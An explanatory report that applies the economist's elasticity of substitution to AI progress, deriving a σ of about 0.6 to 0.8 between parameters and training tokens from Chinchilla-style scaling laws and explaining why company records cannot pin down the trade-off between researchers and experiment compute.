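# Estimating how far compute, data and algorithms can replace one another in AI progress

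## What it means for one input to replace another

Developers improve AI systems by using more computing power, more and better data, and better algorithms. They also train models further after pretraining, the general first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. These inputs can partly replace one another. For example, if a shortage of chips or electricity kept a developer from enlarging pretraining, it could try to compensate with better algorithms, data or later training. How much better these would have to be largely determines how fast AI can advance on a limited supply of chips.

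Economists have long studied how many extra workers a factory would need to maintain its output with one fewer machine. Their tools also apply to AI, as long as inputs and output are defined carefully.

### Isoquants and the elasticity of substitution

A production function is a formula that gives the output for any amounts of inputs. An isoquant is a curve joining every combination of two inputs that yields the same output, drawn on a graph with the amount of one input on each axis. A developer that moves along the curve uses less of one input and just enough more of the other to keep output the same. The slope at any point is the rate at which one input replaces the other. It equals the ratio of their marginal products, where an input's marginal product is the extra output from using a little more of it. As one input becomes scarce, replacing each further unit of it usually takes more of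 the other.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how quickly the trade-off between two inputs worsens as one replaces the other. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the inputs along an isoquant when the rate at which they trade off changes by 1 percent. With a σ of 2, the ratio shifts by 2 percent for each 1 percent change in the rate, so a developer can replace much of one input with the other before the trade-off becomes unfavorable. With a σ of 0.5, the ratio shifts by only 0.5 percent, and the trade-off becomes unfavorable after very little substitution.

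The economists John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced the measure independently in 1932 and 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* (2015) defines it through prices. A firm that minimises its costs picks the mix of inputs at which the trade-off rate equals the ratio of input prices, so σ also measures how strongly the mix responds when relative prices change. This is the useful definition for people outside an AI company, who may be able to estimate what the company pays for chips and staff but cannot observe an isoquant.

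Nothing forces σ to be the same at every point. The usual simplification assumes that it is, which gives the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. For two inputs X₁ and X₂ and output Q:

Q = [a·X₁^ρ + (1 − a)·X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the inputs. Some papers report ρ instead of σ, but each can be calculated from the other.

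At σ = 0 the formula becomes Q = min(X₁, X₂). The inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, and the isoquant is a right angle. At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Q = X₁^a · X₂^(1−a), in which 1 percent more of X₁ always raises output by about a × 1 percent, however scarce X₂ is. As σ grows very large, the formula approaches a weighted sum, a·X₁ + (1 − a)·X₂. The isoquant is then a straight line, and one input replaces the other at a constant rate. The scarce input limits output only when σ is below 1. Economists call such inputs gross complements, and inputs with σ above 1 gross substitutes.

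In the table, both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, so output also starts at 1, and X₂ stays fixed while X₁ grows. The last column addresses the opening question by showing how much X₁ would have to rise to reach the planned output if a developer had planned to raise both inputs tenfold but then found it could not raise X₂.

| σ | Output after a tenfold rise in X₁ | Output after a thousandfold rise in X₁ | Rise in X₁ that matches a tenfold rise in both |
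|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | No rise is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 100-fold |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 28-fold |

When σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much the developer increases X₁. The other two cases have no ceiling, but even at σ = 2, replacing the other input takes a lot of X₁. The three cases differ noticeably only when the inputs are far out of balance. If X₁ rises by only 10 percent, output rises by 4.7 to 5 percent in all three rows.

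### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. In pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An optimisation procedure then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model with broad knowledge but few useful behaviours.

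Post-training covers all the training after that. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to favour those that scored well. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check a solution, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a report on work by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. Running the model after training is called inference. Every answer requires computation, and a model that works through a problem at length before replying uses more.

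Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas. A team with a new way of filtering data might train a dozen small models, half with the filter and half without, and compare them. Those runs use experiment compute, while the run that produces the released model uses training compute. The same chips can train models, run experiments and serve users, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among these uses.

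### Two production functions

Compute therefore enters AI progress in two places, and each has its own production function. The first turns inputs into a trained model:

capability = G(training compute, data, algorithms, post-training)

The second turns research effort into better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it this way:

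dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. K is experiment compute, L is researchers' labour, and F is a CES function that combines them into research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many people work in parallel. The exponent φ determines whether further proportional gains become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and θ is a constant. Labour is a broad category here. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, where engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training.

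The second function's output, A, is an input to the first. A speed-up at one point in this chain produces a smaller speed-up in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay, estimates that AI tools speed up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The effect shrinks because engineering is part of the labour, labour is one input to algorithmic progress alongside experiment compute, and algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60 to 80 percent of total progress. Newsroom America reports that a METR study from November 2026 suggests a larger effect at Anthropic, a doubling of the pace of progress.

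An input may be easy to replace in one function and hard to replace in the other. Take a developer whose stock of chips stays fixed. In the first function, a method that reaches a given capability with a third of the training compute does the work of three times the chips. Researchers often multiply training compute by such gains and call the product effective compute, as an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group, explains. Any formula in which only the product counts has a σ of 1 between algorithms and compute, so better algorithms can go on making up for missing chips without limit. (This holds only if a method's gain is the same at every scale of training.)

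But researchers have to find the method first. Suppose its benefit shows up only in training runs nearly as large as the released model's, and the available chips allow two such runs a year. Ten times as many researchers would then have more ideas waiting to be tested, but still only two runs a year to test them. The claim that "algorithms can replace compute" would be true of the first function, training, but misleading about the second, research, where compute is almost irreplaceable.

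The opposite pattern is equally conceivable. A developer building a model for a language with few written records cannot use training compute to make up for the missing text, but its researchers may be able to answer most of their questions with tiny models. Whitfill and Wu note that labour can save compute when researchers choose and design experiments carefully, while sceptics reply that ideas eventually need a large, expensive test.

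Some models combine the two functions. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model capability as depending on training compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress as depending on investment in compute. A compute slowdown therefore slows capability growth through both smaller training runs and slower algorithmic research. Their assumptions rule out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up progress by improving AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

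### Measuring the output

Capability has no natural unit like the tonnes of a factory's output, so researchers use at least four measures of it. The most basic is loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. Loss is precise and falls smoothly, but users care about a model's answers, which benchmarks score on a set of questions or tasks. A single benchmark distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability. A poor model and a terrible one both score 0 percent, and two excellent models both score 100 percent even if one is better, as Epoch AI explains in its account of why it began combining benchmarks.

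The result of that effort is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

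A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but climbing from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 more index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores, without using compute or release dates. It then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

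METR's time horizon expresses AI capability in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and security tasks, records how long they take, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve of success against the time the tasks take people, and the 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This figure measures task difficulty, and the agent itself usually finishes much faster. The 50 percent rate applies across tasks, not to each one. Among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

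#### Changing the scale

The choice among these measures matters in some ways, but replacing output Q with an increasing function of it, such as its square or logarithm, does not change σ. Input combinations that gave equal output before still do, so the isoquants stay the same. Both marginal products change by the same factor, which cancels out of their ratio. Bergstrom's general CES formula has an extra exponent on output that does not affect σ. *Elasticities of Substitution*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Production Economics*, extends the point to all increasing transformations. For the same reason, λ in the research function above can change without changing the σ between researchers and experiment compute.

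Squaring every output in the earlier table changes the tenfold column from 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 to 3.3, 10 and 19. The last column stays the same, so a developer at σ = 2 still needs 28 times as much X₁.

Growth rates, by contrast, depend on the scale used to measure progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. It also notes that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. If that conversion has held, 14 points a year means that the time horizon doubles about every four months, the same doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's plot. The same progress is therefore linear on one scale and exponential on the other, and neither description is more correct.

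Even the measured change in the pace of progress can depend on the scale used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 90 percent on the index in April 2024 and by 40 percent in time horizon that October. If 5 index points always equalled one doubling of time horizon, the two figures should agree. The gap could come from a changing conversion rate, the different tasks behind the two measures, or noise.

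Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to convert the time a task takes a person into an estimate of how hard it is for an AI. Difficulty barely changes between tasks that take 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model whose time horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore improved far less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

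#### Changing the tasks

Swapping one set of tasks for another, however, can move the isoquants themselves. On a quiz about obscure facts, inference compute is a poor replacement for pretraining, because a model cannot recall a fact that was missing from its training data, however long it reasons. On logic puzzles, longer reasoning may provide much of the benefit of a larger model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) derives a related result from a mathematical model, in which tasks that need complex skills require a large model to begin with and then gain mainly from more tokens at inference, while simpler tasks gain from both model size and tokens. This result is theoretical, and σ could differ for real models on real tasks.

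*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) experimented with a related pair of inputs, model size and data. It held training compute fixed and tested how best to split it between the two, separately for factual questions and for code. The best split depended on the skill. The paper calls skills that favour extra parameters "capacity-hungry" and those that favour extra text "data-hungry". This result shows only that the isoquants differ, because different weights on the inputs (the a in the CES formula) can change the best mix even when σ is the same.

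A combined index averages over differences between kinds of task. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on expert science questions, while many models show the reverse. No single ranking can fit both, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four numbers instead of one. Time horizons also differ between fields, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

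The mix of tasks also changes over the years, as the old ones become too easy for models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. A further METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. An elasticity estimated from coding scores may not hold for this kind of work, and designing good tests is part of what a researcher contributes to the second production function.

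## Trading compute against the amount of data

Training compute and the amount of data are the best-measured pair of inputs to a trained model. Researchers can train hundreds of small models, choosing the size and the amount of text for each, and record the loss. They then fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data. Records of past commercial models don't allow such a clean comparison, because developers usually increased everything at once. A scaling law is in effect a production function, with model size and data as inputs and a lower loss as output.

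### The Chinchilla experiments

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues re-examined this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

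They analysed the runs in three ways. They took models of fixed sizes and varied how long each one trained. They also set nine compute budgets and, within each, traded model size against tokens to find the combination with the lowest loss. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. The formula assumes that the model sees each token only once.

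All three methods led to roughly the same conclusion, that parameters and tokens should increase in equal proportion. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

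The advice held up, but the published numbers in the formula did not. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the runs from a figure in the original paper, working out each loss from the colour of its dot, and repeated the fit. The published formula missed many of these points. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the other two methods agreed with 20. There were two causes. The fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The corrected law is

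L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with a standard error of 0.02 on each exponent. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers deliberately train some small models on far more text than this because small models are cheap at inference.

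### Deriving the elasticity

The elasticity of substitution between parameters and tokens follows from the formula in a few steps. Two abbreviations make them shorter:

u = αA/N^α and v = βB/D^β

A 1 percent increase in parameters lowers the loss by about u/100, and a 1 percent increase in tokens lowers it by about v/100.

1. The marginal product of a parameter is u/N and that of a token is v/D. Their ratio, T = uD/(vN), is the number of extra tokens that can replace one parameter.
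2. Since u shrinks as N^−α and v as D^−β, a small change in the inputs changes T by d ln T = (1 + β)·d ln D − (1 + α)·d ln N.
3. Along an isoquant the loss stays constant, so u·d ln N + v·d ln D = 0.
4. The elasticity is the percentage change in D/N divided by the percentage change in T. Using step 3 to eliminate N gives

σ = (u + v) / [(1 + β)·u + (1 + α)·v]

5. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is C = 6ND. At a fixed C, 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when neither swap helps, which requires u = v. At this compute-optimal point,

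σ = 2 / (2 + α + β)

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, derive the same general formula and obtain σ = 0.76 from the original exponents. The corrected exponents give 0.74. Both values are below 1, so parameters and tokens are gross complements. The value of σ barely changes along an isoquant because it always lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β), a range of 0.73 to 0.74 for the corrected fit. It is therefore almost the same for a small model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

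However, any formula of this type with positive exponents produces a σ below 1, so the experiments could only determine how far below. The evidence that the inputs are complements comes from the formula's good fit and from experiments in which loss levels off when only one input increases. Several such experiments appear below.

The σ between *compute* and tokens is even lower. Replacing N with C/(6D) and repeating the calculation gives a σ of 0 at the compute-optimal point, where extra tokens don't help without extra compute. σ rises towards 1/(1 + α), again 0.74, as data becomes scarcer.

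### How much the estimate varies

Sampling error contributes little to the uncertainty in σ. If both exponents were off by one standard error in the same direction, σ would change by about 0.01. The choice of training runs and formula matters much more.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla formula makes its largest errors where models have far too many or far too few tokens for their size. This is a weakness for anyone interested in substitution, which is about unbalanced combinations. The formula adds the two penalties, so the benefit of extra data cannot depend on model size. In their measurements it does, since increasing both inputs together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a power k:

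L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The power only rescales the output, so the expression for σ stays the same, but the fitted α and β change, and σ changes with them. The table applies the compute-optimal expression to several published fits. Farseer is an existing set of 404 runs with models of up to 6.4 billion parameters, and SK-Grid is a set of 134 runs by Videau's team at Meta, with models of up to 4.9 billion.

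| Training runs | Formula | α | β | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | Additive | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | Additive | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Three model families from 2026 | Additive | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.23 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Farseer | Additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Farseer | With power k | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| SK-Grid | Additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
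| SK-Grid | With power k | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

On SK-Grid, the same runs give 0.75 or 0.60 depending on the formula. The lower figure deserves more weight there because it comes from the new formula, which cut the average error on the largest held-out runs from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. On the original Chinchilla data, Videau and colleagues found a k much closer to 1, so the corrected figure of 0.74 probably needs little revision. The evidence supports a range of 0.6 to 0.8 better than any single number.

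All of these figures also hold the algorithms fixed, since the models within each set share essentially one design and training recipe. They apply to a developer that keeps its methods and changes only the amounts of compute and data. They also describe only small models. Chinchilla used about 200 times the compute of the largest of the nine budgets, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the relationship between compute and the best model size bends slightly as scale increases.

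Finally, these estimates describe average loss. The trade-off for a particular kind of work could differ from the average, because factual questions and code do best with different mixes of parameters and training text.

### The data floor

Suppose a developer has run out of fresh text but can still buy compute. With D fixed, all the extra compute goes into a larger model, and the law becomes

L = E + A·(6D/C)^α + B/D^β

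As C grows, the middle term shrinks towards zero and the other two do not change, so the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β, however much compute the developer adds.

For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected law gives a loss of 1.974, of which 0.081 comes from limited model size and 0.075 from limited data. Enlarging the model without adding data cannot bring the loss below 1.892. Starting from Chinchilla, the table compares a developer that can only enlarge the model with one that increases parameters and tokens equally. The last column shows how much compute the second developer would need to reach the same loss as the first.

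| Increase in compute | Loss with tokens fixed | Loss with both inputs growing | Balanced increase that matches fixed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.929 | 1.921 | 7-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.909 | 1.886 | 20-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 1.900 | 1.863 | 36-fold |
| Unlimited | 1.892 | 1.817 | 62-fold |

A shortage of data matters little at first. A developer with ten times the compute but no new text still gets 85 percent of the improvement that would be possible with enough text. Further increases in compute help much less, and even unlimited compute achieves only as much as a 62-fold increase would with enough text.

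The figure of 62 is much less certain than σ, and it is safer to conclude that a floor exists than to say where it lies. The uncorrected Chinchilla fit gives 22 instead, although its σ is almost the same. The calculation also relies on the additive formula for extremely unbalanced models, where the formula is least accurate.

### Using the same text more than once

The floor assumes a single pass over the data. Developers can also train for several passes, called epochs, which uses more compute to get an effect similar to having more data.

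Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how well repeated text can replace new text in training. They trained more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. Up to about four epochs, repeated text was almost as good as new text. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, had only 0.5 percent higher loss after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion.

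Further repetition brought less and less. They summarised this by replacing D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four epochs are then equivalent to one epoch on 3.7 times as much unique data, and 16 epochs to one on about 10.5 times as much, with a limit of 16 times however many epochs are run. In the Chinchilla example, a sixteenfold increase in effective data would lower the floor from 1.892 to 1.844. This is optimistic because their full formula also discounts parameters beyond the number that the unique data can support.

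Repeating data instead of adding new data also takes much more compute. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss compared with a single compute-optimal epoch, but they used about 7,000 times the compute.

In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff's team observed overfitting but removed most of the affected runs before fitting the formula, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

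Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They first fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the others as if every token were new. The gap between prediction and result was the cost of repetition. In its simplest version, their law adds a penalty for this cost:

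P·R·N/U

The repetition penalty grows with the number of repeats, R, and with the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. The constant P depends on the training recipe. Repeating text still reduces the ordinary data penalty, so the first few epochs help, but eventually the repetition penalty outweighs the gain.

This changes the advice to a developer with spare compute. Muennighoff's team recommended putting most of it into more epochs, but Lovelace's team found that, beyond a certain budget, a larger model with fewer epochs is better. Lovelace's team tested the competing recommendations by training the models. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the model sized by the Chinchilla law had 700 million parameters, trained for 10 epochs and reached a perplexity of 20.4 (perplexity is a version of loss, so lower is better). The model sized by Muennighoff's formula had 950 million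 parameters and reached 19.3 after 7 epochs, while the one sized by the new law had 2.2 billion and reached 17.7 after 3. The test favours the new law, though its largest budget is tiny by commercial standards.

### Pretraining with scarce data and abundant compute

The penalty P depends on how the model is trained. Weight decay, a standard defence against memorisation, continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 percent. A developer with plenty of compute and little text should therefore train differently, and several recent papers examine how much a better training recipe can achieve.

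Kim and colleagues note that the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. To simulate a future in which text is the bottleneck, they trained models on only 200 million tokens and set no limit on compute. Under the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each size.

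They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With this change, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions. The best loss from the standard recipe was 3.75. The tuned recipe has a data floor too, since 3.43 is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, but the floor is considerably lower.

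Replacing one large model with an ensemble, a group of smaller models whose predictions are averaged, lowered the loss further. The models differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the projected limit for a single model of any size. The projected loss was 3.17 when both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

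To express these gains as data, they estimated how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss:

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|
| Best single model trained, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09-fold |
| Projected limit for a single model | 2.29-fold |
| Best ensemble trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75-fold |
| Projected limit for ensembles | 5.17-fold |

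The figures for models the team trained are more reliable than the projected limits, which come from curves fitted to other fitted curves. By the 6ND rule, training the five-model ensemble takes thousands of times the compute of one compute-optimal epoch on the same text. Running it takes five times the compute of running one member, although the team could recover most of an ensemble's benefit by distillation, which means training a single small model on the ensemble's output.

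Part of the gain comes from using more compute on the same text, which is substitution along an isoquant. The rest comes from better algorithms (ensembles and better use of weight decay), which shift the isoquants. The Chinchilla σ applies to fixed algorithms, so a fivefold gain in data efficiency does not contradict it.

Kim and colleagues repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains at each size. Their fitted curves suggest that the new recipe multiplies the value of any amount of data by a roughly constant factor. If so, it would delay a shortage of text but not prevent one. Under the Chinchilla advice, a fourfold annual increase in compute requires twice as many tokens each year. If the supply of text grows by 3 percent a year, a fivefold gain in data efficiency would cover about two and a half years of growth in demand. That estimate assumes that a result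 from at most 1.6 billion tokens holds for the trillions used in commercial training runs, which nobody in these studies tested.

The same team also reports a larger gain from continuing to train Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens scored higher on three mathematics benchmarks than a single model trained on the full set of 73 billion, which the team describes as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The comparison is somewhat tilted toward the ensemble, because the team tuned the batch size and number of epochs for the small dataset but used the default settings for the full one. Still, the experiment has the advantages of measuring benchmark scores instead of loss and starting with a model that people use.

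Another proposal is to change what the model predicts. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, whereas autoregressive models predict the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares how much the two types gain from repeated text and favours diffusion. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this advantage with the usual weight decay. For models with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, diffusion reached a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the autoregressive model. The small remaining difference does not show that diffusion is worse, because the diffusion loss is an upper bound.

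Hiding tokens did help a little when added to ordinary training. Xu and colleagues trained models on both the normal text and a version with some tokens hidden, and estimated that this had the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. It also raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45 to 55 percent, which is only 5 points above the score expected from guessing.

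Their experiments also show quite directly that parameters and data are complements. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens, and tuned the training recipe for each combination. The benefit of extra text grew with the size of the model. The additive Chinchilla formula doesn't allow for this and fitted the results poorly. A formula in which the benefit of data depends on model size had less than a third of the error.

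The largest model trained on 100 million tokens reached a loss of 3.35. According to the better formula, an infinitely large model trained on the same text with the same recipe would reach about 3.31, while one trained on 400 million tokens would reach about 2.83.

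## Why past data struggle to reveal an elasticity

There are no equivalent scaling experiments for the second production function, in which researchers and experiment compute produce better algorithms. Analysts have had to rely on company records of how many people a lab employed, how much compute it used and what it paid for each.

Economists have estimated production functions from records like these since the early 1800s. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015) write in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators* that the effort has not been "an unqualified success". Many of the early problems persist, and most are worse for AI.

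### Same records, different elasticities

Let K be experiment compute, H the number of human researchers, r the price of a unit of compute and w the wage. Technology changes over time, so the CES function needs two more terms, B_K for the productivity of a unit of compute and B_H for the productivity of a researcher. Progress that raises one more than the other is called biased technical change.

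A lab that minimises its costs picks the mix at which the ratio of marginal products equals the ratio of prices:

[a/(1 − a)] · (B_K/B_H)^ρ · (K/H)^(ρ−1) = r/w

Taking logarithms, and using ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, gives

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (σ − 1)·ln(B_K/B_H) + constant

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) lists this as one of the standard equations for estimating σ. An analyst may be able to observe K, H, w and r, but not B_K or B_H.

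Suppose that ln(w/r) rises by 0.4 a year and ln(K/H) by 0.8, so that each year the wage rises 1.5-fold relative to the price of compute, and compute per researcher rises 2.2-fold. If both productivities grow equally fast, the middle term stays constant and σ must be 0.8/0.4 = 2.

But σ = 0.5 fits just as well. The price change then accounts for only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the rise in ln(K/H), and the remaining 0.6 must equal (0.5 − 1) times the change in ln(B_K/B_H). That change is therefore −1.2, so labour's productivity rises 3.3-fold a year relative to compute's. When the inputs are complements, more productive researchers need more compute, so compute per researcher rises even though the lab can't easily swap one for the other.

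Other values work too:

| σ | Yearly change in labour's productivity relative to compute's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2-fold rise |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold rise |
| 0.8 | 11-fold rise |
| 1.5 | Fall of a third |
| 2 | No change |
| 3 | 1.2-fold rise |

The records rule out only σ = 1, because the bias term is then zero and the formula predicts a rise of 0.4 instead of 0.8. Even σ = 1 becomes possible if the weight a drifts over time.

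The bias that σ = 0.5 requires could come from experiments growing larger, rather than from researchers becoming three times as productive every year. Suppose a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the newest models, and those models use 3.3 times as much training compute each year. Each year, a unit of experiment compute is then enough for 3.3 times fewer experiments, which is exactly the required bias. Kim and colleagues put the growth of pretraining compute at fourfold a year, so the assumption about model growth is realistic, though this doesn't test the assumption about experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimate one model without this effect and one with it, and whether they find substitutes or complements depends on which model they use.

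More years of the same trends would only repeat the same equation. Data on output don't help either. Each extra year adds two facts but also two unknowns, B_K and B_H, so for any σ other than 1 an analyst can find values of the unknowns that reproduce that year's output and prices exactly.

σ cannot be recovered from time series of output, inputs and marginal products alone. The analyst also needs changes in input prices that are independent of the bias in technical change. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved this general result in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) summarise it this way in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*.

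The usual workaround is to assume something about the bias, most often that there is none or that it grows at a constant rate. If the rate is constant, the estimate of σ relies on departures from the trend, such as a year when chips were unusually expensive. The example above has no such departures, and in real data the estimate would depend on a handful of unusual years.

The assumption made about bias can change the estimate a great deal. Oberfield and Raval note that a 1976 study of the US economy found a σ of 1 between capital and labour by assuming no bias, while later work that allowed for bias found 0.5 to 0.9.

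Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, are more optimistic. Using simulated data with known answers, they found conditions under which both σ and the bias can be recovered. Fitting the production function and the cost-minimising conditions together helps, as does expressing every variable relative to a baseline. However, Oberfield and Raval cite the same simulations as evidence that σ is hard to recover even with an assumption about the bias. For AI research, this approach would also need a yearly measure of output, meaning the improvement in each lab's algorithms, which no lab publishes.

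### Everything grows at once

Compute, staff and data have all grown over time, which makes their effects hard to separate in the first production function as well. Suppose that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year while training compute grows fourfold. The extra compute might account for all 14 points, or for only 7, with better algorithms adding the other 7. If both trends are perfectly steady, no regression can distinguish between these explanations. Historical estimates of algorithmic progress therefore depend on models that depart from the trend, such as a small recent model that matches a large old one.

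For the second production function, Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that labs' growing training compute explains much of the variation in their data. Their main estimates include firm fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between labs. This is sensible because a lab might use more compute per researcher for reasons unrelated to prices. But the remaining variation is mostly each lab's change over time, which is the trend that causes the problem.

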